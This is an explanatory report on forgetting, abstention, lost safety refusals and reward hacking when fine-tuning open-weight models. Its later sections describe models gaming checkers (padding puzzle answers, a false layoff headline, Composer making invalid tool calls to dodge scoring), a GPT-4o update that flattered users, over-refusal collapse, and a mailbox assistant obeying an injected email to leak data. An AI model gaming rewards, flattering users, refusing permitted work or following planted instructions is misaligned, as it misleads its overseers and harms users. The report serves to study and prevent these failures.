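*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why GRPO's KL penalty, which covers only the training prompts, may not protect other abilities. The loss on an old task has an upper limit that depends on the divergence on that task's text, so limiting the divergence on the new task protects the old one only if their texts are similar.

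Replay deals with this by including old material in training. For SFT, the usual form adds a second term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

The first term rewards fitting the new examples, the second penalises changes on old text, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Most publishers of open-weight models keep their training data private, so a company usually has no old text to replay.

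Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a model can write the passages used to preserve its general abilities during further training. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its original training data, including the summary of a medical trial, a history of Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on those passages. The model learned Verilog and lost almost nothing on three tests of science and general knowledge. Without the penalty, it lost some of its science and general knowledge.

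Substitute text from another model's training data worked equally well, but only with the same penalty. Simply training the model to reproduce that text made it forget more than using no replay, probably because it then had two new things to learn. A company that mixes general chat data from the internet into its training set to preserve general ability could make the same mistake.

Replay has limits too. Marek and colleagues trained very small models for so long that the models had little capacity left and could learn new material only by losing old material. Small open-weight models are the cheapest to serve, but publishers often train them on very large amounts of text, which may leave them less spare capacity. In another of the team's experiments, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full training. That test used a model with 205 million parameters and a single low learning rate, so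 it is weak evidence about a rank-1 adapter trained with RL. But it is another reason not to assume that a small adapter does little damage.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses replay in a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one. With SFT on new examples alone, the best fit eventually gives the old behaviour no probability. If a tenth of the examples are old, the best fit gives it a probability of a tenth. For RL, the analysis assumes that the target already includes the old behaviour, and replay helps mainly when a batch happens to contain no examples of it. A reward for finding emails includes no such target, so the theory's protection against forgetting under RL may not carry over to a project like ART·E.

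*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) gives a practical example of adding Welsh and better command-line skills to Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. Drayson used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with a rank-16 adapter. The unmodified model had written 22% of the training examples. Training took just over nine hours on eight accelerators.

The model solved 29 of 55 command-line tasks, up from 24, and its score on a 400-question Welsh knowledge test rose from 56% to 61.25%. Its scores on school maths (94.0% against 93.6%) and one test of instruction following stayed level. There was no run at this size without replay, so it isn't clear how much capability the model would have lost without it.

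Drayson compared training with and without replay on a 4-billion-parameter model. Training without replay lowered the instruction-following score from 88.7% to 86.1% and the maths score from 85.8% to 81.7%. With replay, instruction following ended at 88.2% and maths at 81.1%. The replayed examples were chats and instructions, which may explain why they didn't help with maths. Drayson also changed other settings between these runs, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of replay.

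### A company that checked

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, is one of the few companies to publish results on a wide range of other abilities. *Thomson*, by Chen (a different Chen), Parker and colleagues, describes how the company adapted the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B to legal, tax and news work in 2026. They write that their method almost completely eliminates forgetting and that coding is the only area with a mild loss.

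The overall average rose from 73.0 to 78.5. Several abilities outside the target areas improved, including work with long documents, which rose from 53.0 to 75.3. But coding fell by about a tenth, from 43.9 to 39.9. Factual accuracy, which matters to a company selling legal research, fell from 76.2 to 73.7, and robustness, one of the safety measures, fell from 66.7 to 60.3. A smaller Thomson model with 35 billion parameters improved in both factual accuracy and robustness, so those two declines may not be a general effect of the method. The smaller model's coding score also fell.

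"Almost no forgetting" is still a fair description of the average, but achieving it required close attention throughout. The team replayed old material at each stage and tested its intermediate models on a reduced set of benchmarks, using about 10% to 15% of the questions in each. For the final results, it used the full sets and added benchmarks it hadn't been monitoring.

A small company can copy the project's monitoring but can't repeat the whole project, because the final training run cost less than $450,000 and total development about $40 million. The project also combined further training on text, learning from preferred answers and RL on many kinds of task. Its result shows that a model can learn a profession without losing much else, but the effect of rewarding a 14-billion-parameter model several thousand times for a single task could be different.

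The academic experiments are closer to that in size. Their models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and most runs made one or two passes through the data, as ART·E did. But they used models from 2024, and the tasks were mostly short questions with answers a program could check. None of the direct comparisons of SFT and RL trained a language model to work through a mailbox over several turns with a judge model grading the result. The experiments also don't cover much longer runs or training that a company continues every month.

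### When a company with one task should care

Some lost abilities don't matter. A mailbox assistant that can no longer write Python, for example, is no worse at its job. A company that controls every prompt its model receives can accept quite large losses.

But a single request often depends on more than the trained skill. For example, a business user might ask when Sherry is moving and want a one-sentence reply in German. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses maths questions that also restrict the form of the answer, such as by allowing only lowercase letters. A model that solves the problem but ignores the restriction fails. In that study, SFT lowered general abilities, including instruction following and understanding of other languages, by an average of 33.2 points.

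Instruction following seems particularly easy to damage. In the tool-calling run that lost 10.7 points on average, IFEval fell from 73.3% to 40.1%, while MMLU fell only from 71.8% to 70.5%. A company that tested its model only on multiple-choice questions would have missed the damage. Joshi and colleagues saw this pattern at high learning rates generally, with scores falling by 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written answer and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options.

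An acceptable average can hide the same problem. The chemistry run that lost only 1.4 points overall lost 9 points on IFEval and gained almost 6 on programming. Self-distillation, the on-policy method, lost nearly 16 points on IFEval after the same training. If the specialist has to obey instructions about length, tone or format, the company should set a separate limit on the loss of that ability instead of averaging it with programming.

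The main comparisons of SFT and RL used benchmarks in English, so they don't show whether a company's assistant still understands Portuguese, for example. To test this, the company could translate a few hundred of its own test questions and compare the base model's answers with the specialist's. If the specialist must sometimes return a table or fill in another program's form, the company should test those formats too, since training may have rewarded only one. Changed search tools and lost refusals need separate tests.

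A model can also forget parts of the task it is being trained on. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked which maths problems a model could solve during GRPO. Average accuracy levelled off, but the model kept forgetting how to solve some problems while learning to solve others. Questions it always gets right give no training signal, so updates from other questions can undo what it learned. Bringing solved questions back for review reduced this forgetting. The mailbox assistant could similarly get worse at questions about dates while improving at questions about names, with no change in its overall score. Comparing its answers to individual questions between saved versions would reveal this.

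Forgetting also matters when a company wants to reuse the model for another task. Joshi and colleagues trained one model on chemistry and then on tool calls. With a higher learning rate, the model did well on tool calls but lost much of its chemistry ability, while a lower rate and smaller batches let it keep both. A company that uses LoRA can avoid the problem by training a separate adapter for each task on the original base model, as long as no request needs two adapters at once.

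## Controlled experiments on invented answers, refusals and safety

Most of the benchmarks in the forgetting experiments count only right answers. Suppose a base model gets 70 of 100 questions right, says "I don't know" to 20 and gets 10 wrong. After training, it answers all 100, getting 72 right and 28 wrong. Its accuracy has risen by two points, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

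Researchers have mostly studied invented answers separately from the loss of refusals of harmful requests.

### Why guessing pays

The usual reward for short questions, according to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including an admission of uncertainty. A guess that is right 20% of the time then earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Guessing wins however unlikely the guess is to be right. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the same guess earns

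$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$$

and the model does better by declining. For a penalty of $\lambda$, answering beats declining only if the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Raising the penalty from 1 to 4 raises the threshold from 50% to 80%. ART·E's reward likewise scored a wrong answer well below an admission of failure.

GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so the effect of training on "I don't know" depends on how the reward treats wrong answers. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one question, of which one is right, four are wrong and three are "I don't know". If wrong answers carry no penalty, the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, "I don't know" gets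 +0.54 and each wrong answer gets −0.90. Without the penalty, training can never encourage "I don't know", because even when no attempt is right, all eight get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the two rewards on Llama 3.1 8B, using factual questions that came with retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
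|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RL, only right answers score | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| RL, wrong answers cost 1 point | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and halved the wrong answers. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained without it was wrong nearly every time, while the model trained with it declined to answer 84.5% of them. Accuracy fell further on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. Right answers dropped from 26.1% to 15.0%, and wrong answers from 73.7% to 15.9%.

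### Maths problems with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether RL makes models answer unanswerable questions. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems to make them unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition contradictory. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 and 7/17. The rewritten version left out the starting number, so many sequences fit. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

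Two of the researchers checked 300 of the rewritten problems and found that about 87% were unanswerable, so some of the training data was mislabelled. The researchers' own test used 246 problems that people had verified. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

Ordinary RL reduced how often models declined unanswerable questions, by more than 80% in some cases. But the models already declined too few of them before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined only 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

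Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares ordinary RL with training on this mix.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | School maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
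| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, were unlike anything the models had seen in training. Shi and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. That may be so, but all the answerable test questions were maths, so a model that declined every factual question, answerable or not, would also have scored 100% in the third column.

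The right share of unanswerable problems in the training data also varied. A share of 1% had very little effect. The smallest model declined to answer about 90% of unanswerable questions once they made up 30% of its training. At 50%, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

### The same remedy for a search assistant

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data was an unreliable remedy in a model that searches for its answers, a setup much closer to ART·E. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia by SFT on 5,000 transcripts from a larger model, then ran GRPO on 5,000 questions. With no reward for declining, the model answered 54.4% of the test questions correctly and declined 0.2%. Making 30% of the training questions unanswerable raised the share it declined to only 1.8%. Without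 the SFT stage, the same 30% made the model decline 52.2% of questions, and accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%.

After SFT this model hardly ever declined, so nearly all its attempts at an unanswerable question would be wrong, and GRPO would have nothing to compare. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. On open-ended maths, its 2-billion-parameter Granite model said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training and never after RL, although the penalty was 1 point for a wrong answer and only a quarter of a point for declining. When the model was first given SFT with "I don't know" as the example answer to a random 30% of questions, it declined 39% of the test problems after RL, but its accuracy was 35%, down from 46% before any training.

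A company that plans to add unanswerable questions should therefore first count how often its base model declines them. If it never does, the company needs a better prompt or a few SFT examples before it starts RL.

### Paying the model to decline

Another approach is to give "I don't know" a small reward of its own. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored a correct short answer 1, "I don't know" 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and an unreadable one −0.2. A quarter of the maths problems in training had no answer. Training also included questions that needed long answers, which a judge model graded claim by claim.

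| Percentage | MiMo-7B before | MiMo-7B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 71.1 | 85.9 | 53.9 | 96.5 |
| Unanswerable maths problems declined | 40.6 | 84.4 | 5.5 | 74.2 |
| Trivia questions right | 36.5 | 45.9 | 33.7 | 45.4 |
| Trivia questions wrong | 61.5 | 27.9 | 65.9 | 28.9 |
| AIME 2024 maths | 49.2 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
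| AIME 2025 maths | 39.2 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 47.5 |

The trivia results are the most convincing because those questions do have answers. Both models gave far fewer wrong answers and more right ones, so they weren't just declining to answer everything.

On competition maths, MiMo improved a lot, while Qwen3-4B scored the same on one year's AIME problems and 2.5 points lower on the other year's. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 2.5 points is less than one problem. In a second version, where the judge was given the final text without a summary of the reasoning, Qwen3-4B fell to 55.0% and 43.3%, a loss of about two problems on each year's set. Wang and colleagues suspect that their maths data were worse than the data Qwen's publisher had used. MiMo gained 13 to 16 points from the same training, so rewarding "I don't know" doesn't seem to harm maths in itself.

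On questions about a supplied document, MiMo's long answers went from an average of 14.2 separate claims to 5.4, while the share of answers without a false claim rose from 35.0% to 79.4%. An answer with no claims counted as correct. Some of the improvement is real, but some may come from making fewer claims.

The 0.1 reward for "I don't know" was enough, which is a little surprising because in theory it makes declining worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 10%. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a single "I don't know" among wrong answers gets the same advantage whether it earned 0.1 or 1.

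### Models that decline everything

Rewarding a model for declining can make it decline too often. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the SFT stage and gave a reward of 0.05 for declining, the search model declined 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. Saying "not enough information" was much easier than searching, and it earned the reward every time. A reward of 0.2 did less damage after SFT, when the model could already search. The model declined 23.9% of questions, and accuracy fell from 55.2% to 48.8%.

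A reward for "I don't know" that works for one model may make another decline too many questions to be useful. Jha and colleagues gave two small models the same rewards on medical exam questions, with −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for "I don't know". Qwen3-4B declined 16% of the questions and Granite declined 78%. When "I don't know" earned 0.3 instead, Qwen3-4B declined 41% and Granite declined all of them. The test had only about 100 questions, but the gaps between the models are too large to be chance.

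Penalties for wrong answers can cause the same collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how. Suppose the model gets 90% right on half of the training questions and 20% right on the other half. With a penalty of 4.5 for each wrong answer, it should answer the first half, where it would earn an average of 0.45 a question, and decline the second. But answering everything would earn an average of −1.48 a question, so becoming less willing to answer questions in general raises the reward. Training therefore makes the model less willing to answer even the questions it can get right.

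In the researchers' experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model's collapse into not answering took ten updates. On a set of easier questions, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1%, although it still got at least 94% right when the researchers forced it to answer. The KL penalty didn't help, because its pull towards the base model also fades as the probability of answering approaches zero. A 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates. During the collapse, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

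Che and colleagues chose their mix of questions to produce this result, and each attempt began with an explicit choice between answering and declining. Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1 on a different mix and saw no collapse. A company can check its risk before training by having the base model answer every training question and averaging the rewards. If the average is negative, the penalty is probably too high for the start of training. A base model with 40% accuracy, like ART·E's, would fail this check at a penalty of 1, though it could still avoid collapse if its searching improved quickly enough.

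Zhang and colleagues tested a more careful design. They measured how often the model could answer each training question and gave it a larger reward for declining the ones it usually got wrong. They reduced that reward whenever the model declined too often. The model then answered 52.9% of questions correctly and 27.9% incorrectly. The flat reward of 0.2 for declining had produced about as many wrong answers but only 48.8% correct ones.

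Che and colleagues instead remove the choice of whether to answer from training. The model answers every question and estimates the probability that its answer is right, and the reward covers both. After training, the company's software withholds any answer with an estimate below a chosen threshold. If a mailbox assistant gives a date with an estimate of 60%, the software would show it under a threshold of 50% but not under one of 80%. The company could change the threshold without retraining. In the experiments, a small added component computed the estimate from the model's internal state, which is possible with an open-weight model. Che and colleagues haven't tested whether the method works as well when the model writes the estimate in words.

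### RL with checkable rewards and harmful requests

A model can become better at admitting ignorance and still lose its refusals of harmful requests. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied refusals in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. Most of the team worked at Amazon, which sells RL training. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that had been trained by RL on maths or code, with a program checking the answers. They compared each model with its base model on 1,418 harmful requests from five sets, which covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical danger and harmful requests in general. One automatic grader marked each reply as harmful or not, and another rated its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

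Across the RL models, the share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, and the 0-to-4 rating barely changed. Two models trained by SFT on written-out reasoning gave harmful replies 24.8 percentage points more often than their base model. Cho and colleagues conclude that RL with checkable rewards preserves safety. Results on the largest of the five sets, which has 1,000 requests, support that conclusion less clearly.

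| Base model | Training | Harmful replies before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

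The first row strongly affects the average, and it is a maths model that already answered most harmful requests before RL. A company would normally start from one of the Instruct models, and all three of those became slightly worse on this set. The 32-billion-parameter model's rise of 5.8 points is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, though the same model barely changed on the other four sets. RL did some damage to safety here, but far less than SFT. The comparison with SFT is loose, because other groups had trained the two SFT models on different data.

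The theory behind the result depends on a strong assumption. Cho and colleagues group a model's possible replies to a prompt into types, each with a fixed chance $g$ of earning the reward and a fixed chance $s$ of being safe. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible trained model multiplies the probability of each type by $w = e^{g/\beta}$ and rescales. The change in safety is then

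$$\Delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where both terms are calculated on the base model's replies. If earning the reward has nothing to do with being safe, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. That is plausible for algebra, since a correct solution is no more dangerous than a wrong one.

It is less plausible for a mailbox assistant. Suppose the training questions include a request for a colleague's password, the base model refuses it 90% of the time, and the reward is 1 for finding the answer and 0 for refusing. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal trained model would refuse only 55% of the time. With *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04, it would almost never refuse. This could happen even if the reward's designers intended no harm. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) found in *Bait* that a reward designed to be harmful can undo a model's safety training.

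### A hundred harmless examples

Ordinary SFT can remove refusals very quickly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of harmless everyday instructions and answers, then counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. In two of the rows below, the model had first received 256 extra safety examples, which brought its compliance down to zero.

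| Harmful requests answered | Before | All weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, extra safety training | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, extra safety training | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |

General benchmarks showed little sign of Qwen's lost refusals. After 100 examples, its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts, fell from 85.9% to 85.2%, and its MMLU score dropped by less than five points. Llama lost almost 14 points on MMLU, which suggests that the training was fairly harsh. All the full-weight runs made five passes through the data at one learning rate. Joshi and colleagues avoided most of the forgetting in their SFT experiments with gentler settings, which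 might also have preserved some of the refusals here.

LoRA helped a lot with 100 examples and much less with 5,000. The 5,000-example result is more relevant to a company with a few thousand training questions.

The lost refusals were easy to restore. Ten safety examples reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. Guo and colleagues think this works because the model still detects harmful requests and only the final step of turning that detection into a refusal has broken. They restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing by copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one. A company that repairs a model with safety examples would still have to check that it hasn't started refusing ordinary customers.

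Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation for the speed. They argue that refusals depend on a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can move. The first updates on an unrelated task almost certainly miss those directions, but the curvature of the loss can bend later updates towards them. They prove that when this happens, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time could multiply the damage by sixteen.

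This theory conflicts with Cho and colleagues' more reassuring one because each leaves something out. Cho and colleagues consider the ideal set of replies to each prompt separately, as if training on algebra couldn't affect the reply to a request for help with fraud. In a real network the same weights produce both replies, and Springer and colleagues analyse that sharing. However, their proof covers fine-tuning on a fixed objective, not a model that learns from its own changing attempts.

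*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless data weakens safety most when it trains the model to answer things it used to refuse. Some businesses have such data without knowing it. A pharmacy's customers ask about overdoses and a locksmith's ask how to open doors, and a cautious base model may refuse both. The business needs the model to answer these questions, but training it to do so may also make it more willing to answer people who aren't customers.

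### The comparison nobody has made

The RL and SFT results differ in too many ways to show which difference protects refusals. In RL, the model learned from its own attempts at maths and code, which a program scored. In Guo and colleagues' SFT, it copied another model's answers to general instructions. RL on a model's own attempts tends to change the model less, which probably helps. The subject might also help, since a maths solution looks nothing like a reply to a harmful request, whereas a helpful answer to an everyday instruction looks quite similar to one.

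None of these studies fairly tested how SFT and RL on a business task affect a model's safety. In a fair test, researchers would train one instruction-tuned model on one business task, such as answering support emails, by SFT and by RL until both versions did the task equally well, and then compare how often each complied with harmful requests. They would do this once with all the weights and once with LoRA, and would score the RL attempts with a judge model, as a real company would. The RL evidence comes from rewards that have little to do with safety, whereas a reward for satisfying customers or completing their requests could easily favour compliance. Until somebody runs this comparison, a company can't infer from the maths results that its own model is safe.

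### A model that reads customers' messages and uses tools

The safety experiments gave the model harmful requests directly and graded the text of its replies. A mailbox assistant also reads emails from strangers, and one of them might contain an instruction, such as to forward a customer list to an outside address. If training has rewarded the model for following any instruction in its input, it may obey, and with a tool for sending email it would leak the list. The harmful-request scores in these studies don't measure this risk, so a model could score well and still be vulnerable.

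Invented answers also matter more when software acts on them. A customer-service model that invents an order number could refund the wrong person. The penalty for a wrong answer should therefore reflect the harm the action could do. If a wrong refund does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should act only when its estimated chance of being right is at least 90%, and otherwise pass the request to a person.

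In training, a company could remove the relevant emails from a tenth of its cases and give full reward for saying that the answer isn't there. It could also add requests that the assistant should refuse and score refusals as correct, so that the reward no longer favours compliance. The software can also limit the harm from a bad decision, for example by letting the search tool open only the user's own mailbox and by asking a person to confirm before it sends anything.

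## Training records: models that earn the reward without doing the task

A training run leaves a log of the average reward at each step and, if the company saves them, the model's attempts at the task. When a model is reward hacking, the reward rises but the attempts don't get better and may get worse. This looks like success in the log, but reading the attempts reveals the problem.

### A word puzzle and a false headline

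Corbitt described two such incidents at OpenPipe. In one, an engineer was training a model to play Connections, a New York Times puzzle in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. The model made no progress at first. Around step 40 its score shot up, and the engineer announced that it had solved the game. When the team looked at its answers, they found that it was putting all 16 words in every group. The checker gave this a perfect score because it didn't verify that each group had only four words.

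Corbitt doesn't say how the team fixed the checker, but counting the words in each group would work. The checker looked for the right words and ignored the wrong ones, which is an easy mistake to repeat in a business task. If an invoice checker searches the model's output for the correct total, a model that lists every amount on the invoice will always pass.

The other incident came from Corbitt's own attempt to train a model to write titles for Hacker News, a technology site where readers vote on stories. According to Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, an interview with Corbitt, he collected about 100,000 stories with their vote counts and trained a second model to predict the votes from a story and its title. The first model's reward was the predicted vote count. Its titles improved for a while, and it learned real preferences of the site's readers, such as their dislike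 of capitalising every word.

Then the average predicted score jumped from about 3 votes to about 180. Corbitt read the titles and found that the model was ignoring the articles and giving every one the same headline, which said that Google was laying off 80% of its workforce. Corbitt put the jump at around step 1,200 in the talk, but in the later interview recalled about 100 steps and layoffs of 75%. The talk is probably the better source because it showed the training curve.

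The fix was a judge model that compared each title with its article. Any title that made a claim the article didn't support scored zero, and training then went smoothly.

The vote predictor had learned from real stories, whose titles mostly matched their contents, so it had few examples to teach it that a false title should score badly. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calling this kind of learned scorer "just a vibe check". Karpathy added that a model trained against one soon learns to game it.

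The way GRPO calculates advantages could explain why a trick like this took over so quickly. Suppose the model writes eight titles for an article, and the predictor gives seven honest ones about 3 votes each and a false one 180. The false title gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others about −0.38 each. The advantages of an honest title with 5 votes and one with 2 would differ by only about 0.05, so the model learns almost nothing about which honest titles are better. Once all eight titles are the same false one, they earn the same reward, and GRPO no longer gives the model any signal to return to honest titles.

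### Judges that can be swayed

Corbitt says that when a judge model scores the attempts, customers often find after a short first run that the answers have become much too long, because the judge scores long answers higher. Even a slight bias can cause this, since GRPO magnifies small reward differences between attempts that are otherwise equally good, as it does with an efficiency bonus.

A judge that is accurate before training can become unreliable during it. Suppose the base model answers 40% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts all the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right 98.8% of the time. Random mistakes would do little harm, but if the judge accepts those wrong answers because they cite an email by date, the model can learn to cite a date every time. The reward could then approach 100% while the model still gets only 40% of the questions right.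 The company has to test the judge again on the trained model's answers, because training changes the answers the judge grades.

Adding a second judge to monitor for cheating helps, as it did with the headlines, where the judge could check each title against its article. But the model can learn to fool the second judge too. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, reports some cases of this. It also compares penalising the attempts that a monitor flags with excluding them from training. Penalties prevented more hacking, but when the monitor was inaccurate, they damaged the model's coding ability more than exclusion did, presumably because they also punished honest work.

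### Simulated customers and closed tickets

A company training a support assistant can have another language model play the customer, but that model may be too easily satisfied. It might accept a confident explanation of a refund when a real customer would notice that the money hadn't arrived, and the assistant would then learn to sound confident rather than issue the refund.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor, which makes a code editor, says that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and tries tricks in the simulation to get a better reward.

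Training on real outcomes avoids the need for a simulated customer, but the company still has to measure those outcomes. Counting closed tickets is tempting because the support software already records them. Suppose an assistant solves 60 of 100 customers' problems, and those 60 tickets are closed. It then starts asking for the same order number repeatedly. Half of the other 40 customers give up, and the software closes their tickets after a week without a reply. The assistant now has 80 closed tickets but has solved no more problems. Leaving out reopened tickets wouldn't help, because customers who have given up don't reopen them. The company would have to ask a sample of customers whether their problem was solved.

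### A coding assistant trained on its users

Cursor's editor includes Composer, an AI model that writes and changes code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. It can release a new version every five hours.

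Composer, which reads files and runs commands through tool calls, learned two ways to avoid a bad score. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any attempt with an invalid call, so those failures never counted against it.

Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, but it could happen without any plan. On a hard task most valid attempts fail, and training on each failure makes valid attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 100%, broken calls, which training never discouraged, become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. A company that screens out bad attempts instead of penalising them could create the same loophole.

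Composer also started to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many. The share of responses with an edit fell steeply, much as the search models came to decline nearly every question. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

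Once these problems were under control, the training improved the product. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and latency fell by 10.3%. The survival of edits is a fairly good measure because users have a reason to remove code that doesn't work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking less likely to succeed, since they complain when the model doesn't help them. This works only if users notice the problem. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for which OpenAI used a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal outweighed the main rewards, and the model became so flattering that it encouraged a user who claimed to be God. The new version had done well on OpenAI's benchmarks, and users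 in comparison tests preferred it. Expert testers said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery before release.

A small company would also struggle to copy Cursor's method because it has too little traffic. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy even with billions of tokens per update, and that it needs large batches.

### How easy the tricks are to notice

Corbitt now starts each project by having the judge score some outputs. The customer reads a few that scored high and a few that scored low, and they adjust the judge's instructions until the scores look right. They then train for 30 or 40 steps and read the outputs again, repeating this three to eight times before starting a long run. Corbitt says reward hacking isn't really an issue with this process, because a model that has found a trick uses it as often as it can. Correcting the reward and starting again is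 also affordable when a run costs a few dozen to a few hundred dollars.

This is good advice, but a run of 30 or 40 steps would have ended just as the puzzle score began to rise quickly and, if the talk's figure is right, more than 1,000 steps before the false headline appeared. Somebody also has to keep reading attempts during the long run, especially after the reward jumps suddenly.

Some tricks are also much less conspicuous than the false headline. If a share $f$ of attempts uses a trick, the chance of seeing it at least once in $m$ randomly chosen attempts is

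$$1-(1-f)^m$$

If a model uses a trick in half of its attempts, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly include it. If it uses the trick in 2% of attempts, a sample of 20 has only a one-in-three chance of including it, and a 95% chance takes a sample of 149. Composer's broken tool calls were concentrated on tasks it was likely to fail. Those attempts were discarded without a score, so reading the best- and worst-scored attempts wouldn't have revealed them. A company should therefore read some of the attempts that its software discards.

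A reader can miss a trick even when the training records show it. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and judge models can both be unreliable. The benchmark instead plants loopholes in its tasks, and a program can detect when a model uses one. For the mailbox assistant, the loophole could be a fake file of answers that only a cheating model would open.

Another method is to score some attempts twice, with an insecure checker and a secure one. A growing gap between the two scores suggests hacking. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI trained models with the insecure checker and found that the gap grew about five times more slowly than the models learned to earn the reward. It couldn't produce high rates of hacking in any run it could afford. Part of the gap came from honest attempts with bugs, which the insecure checker passed because it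 had too few tests.

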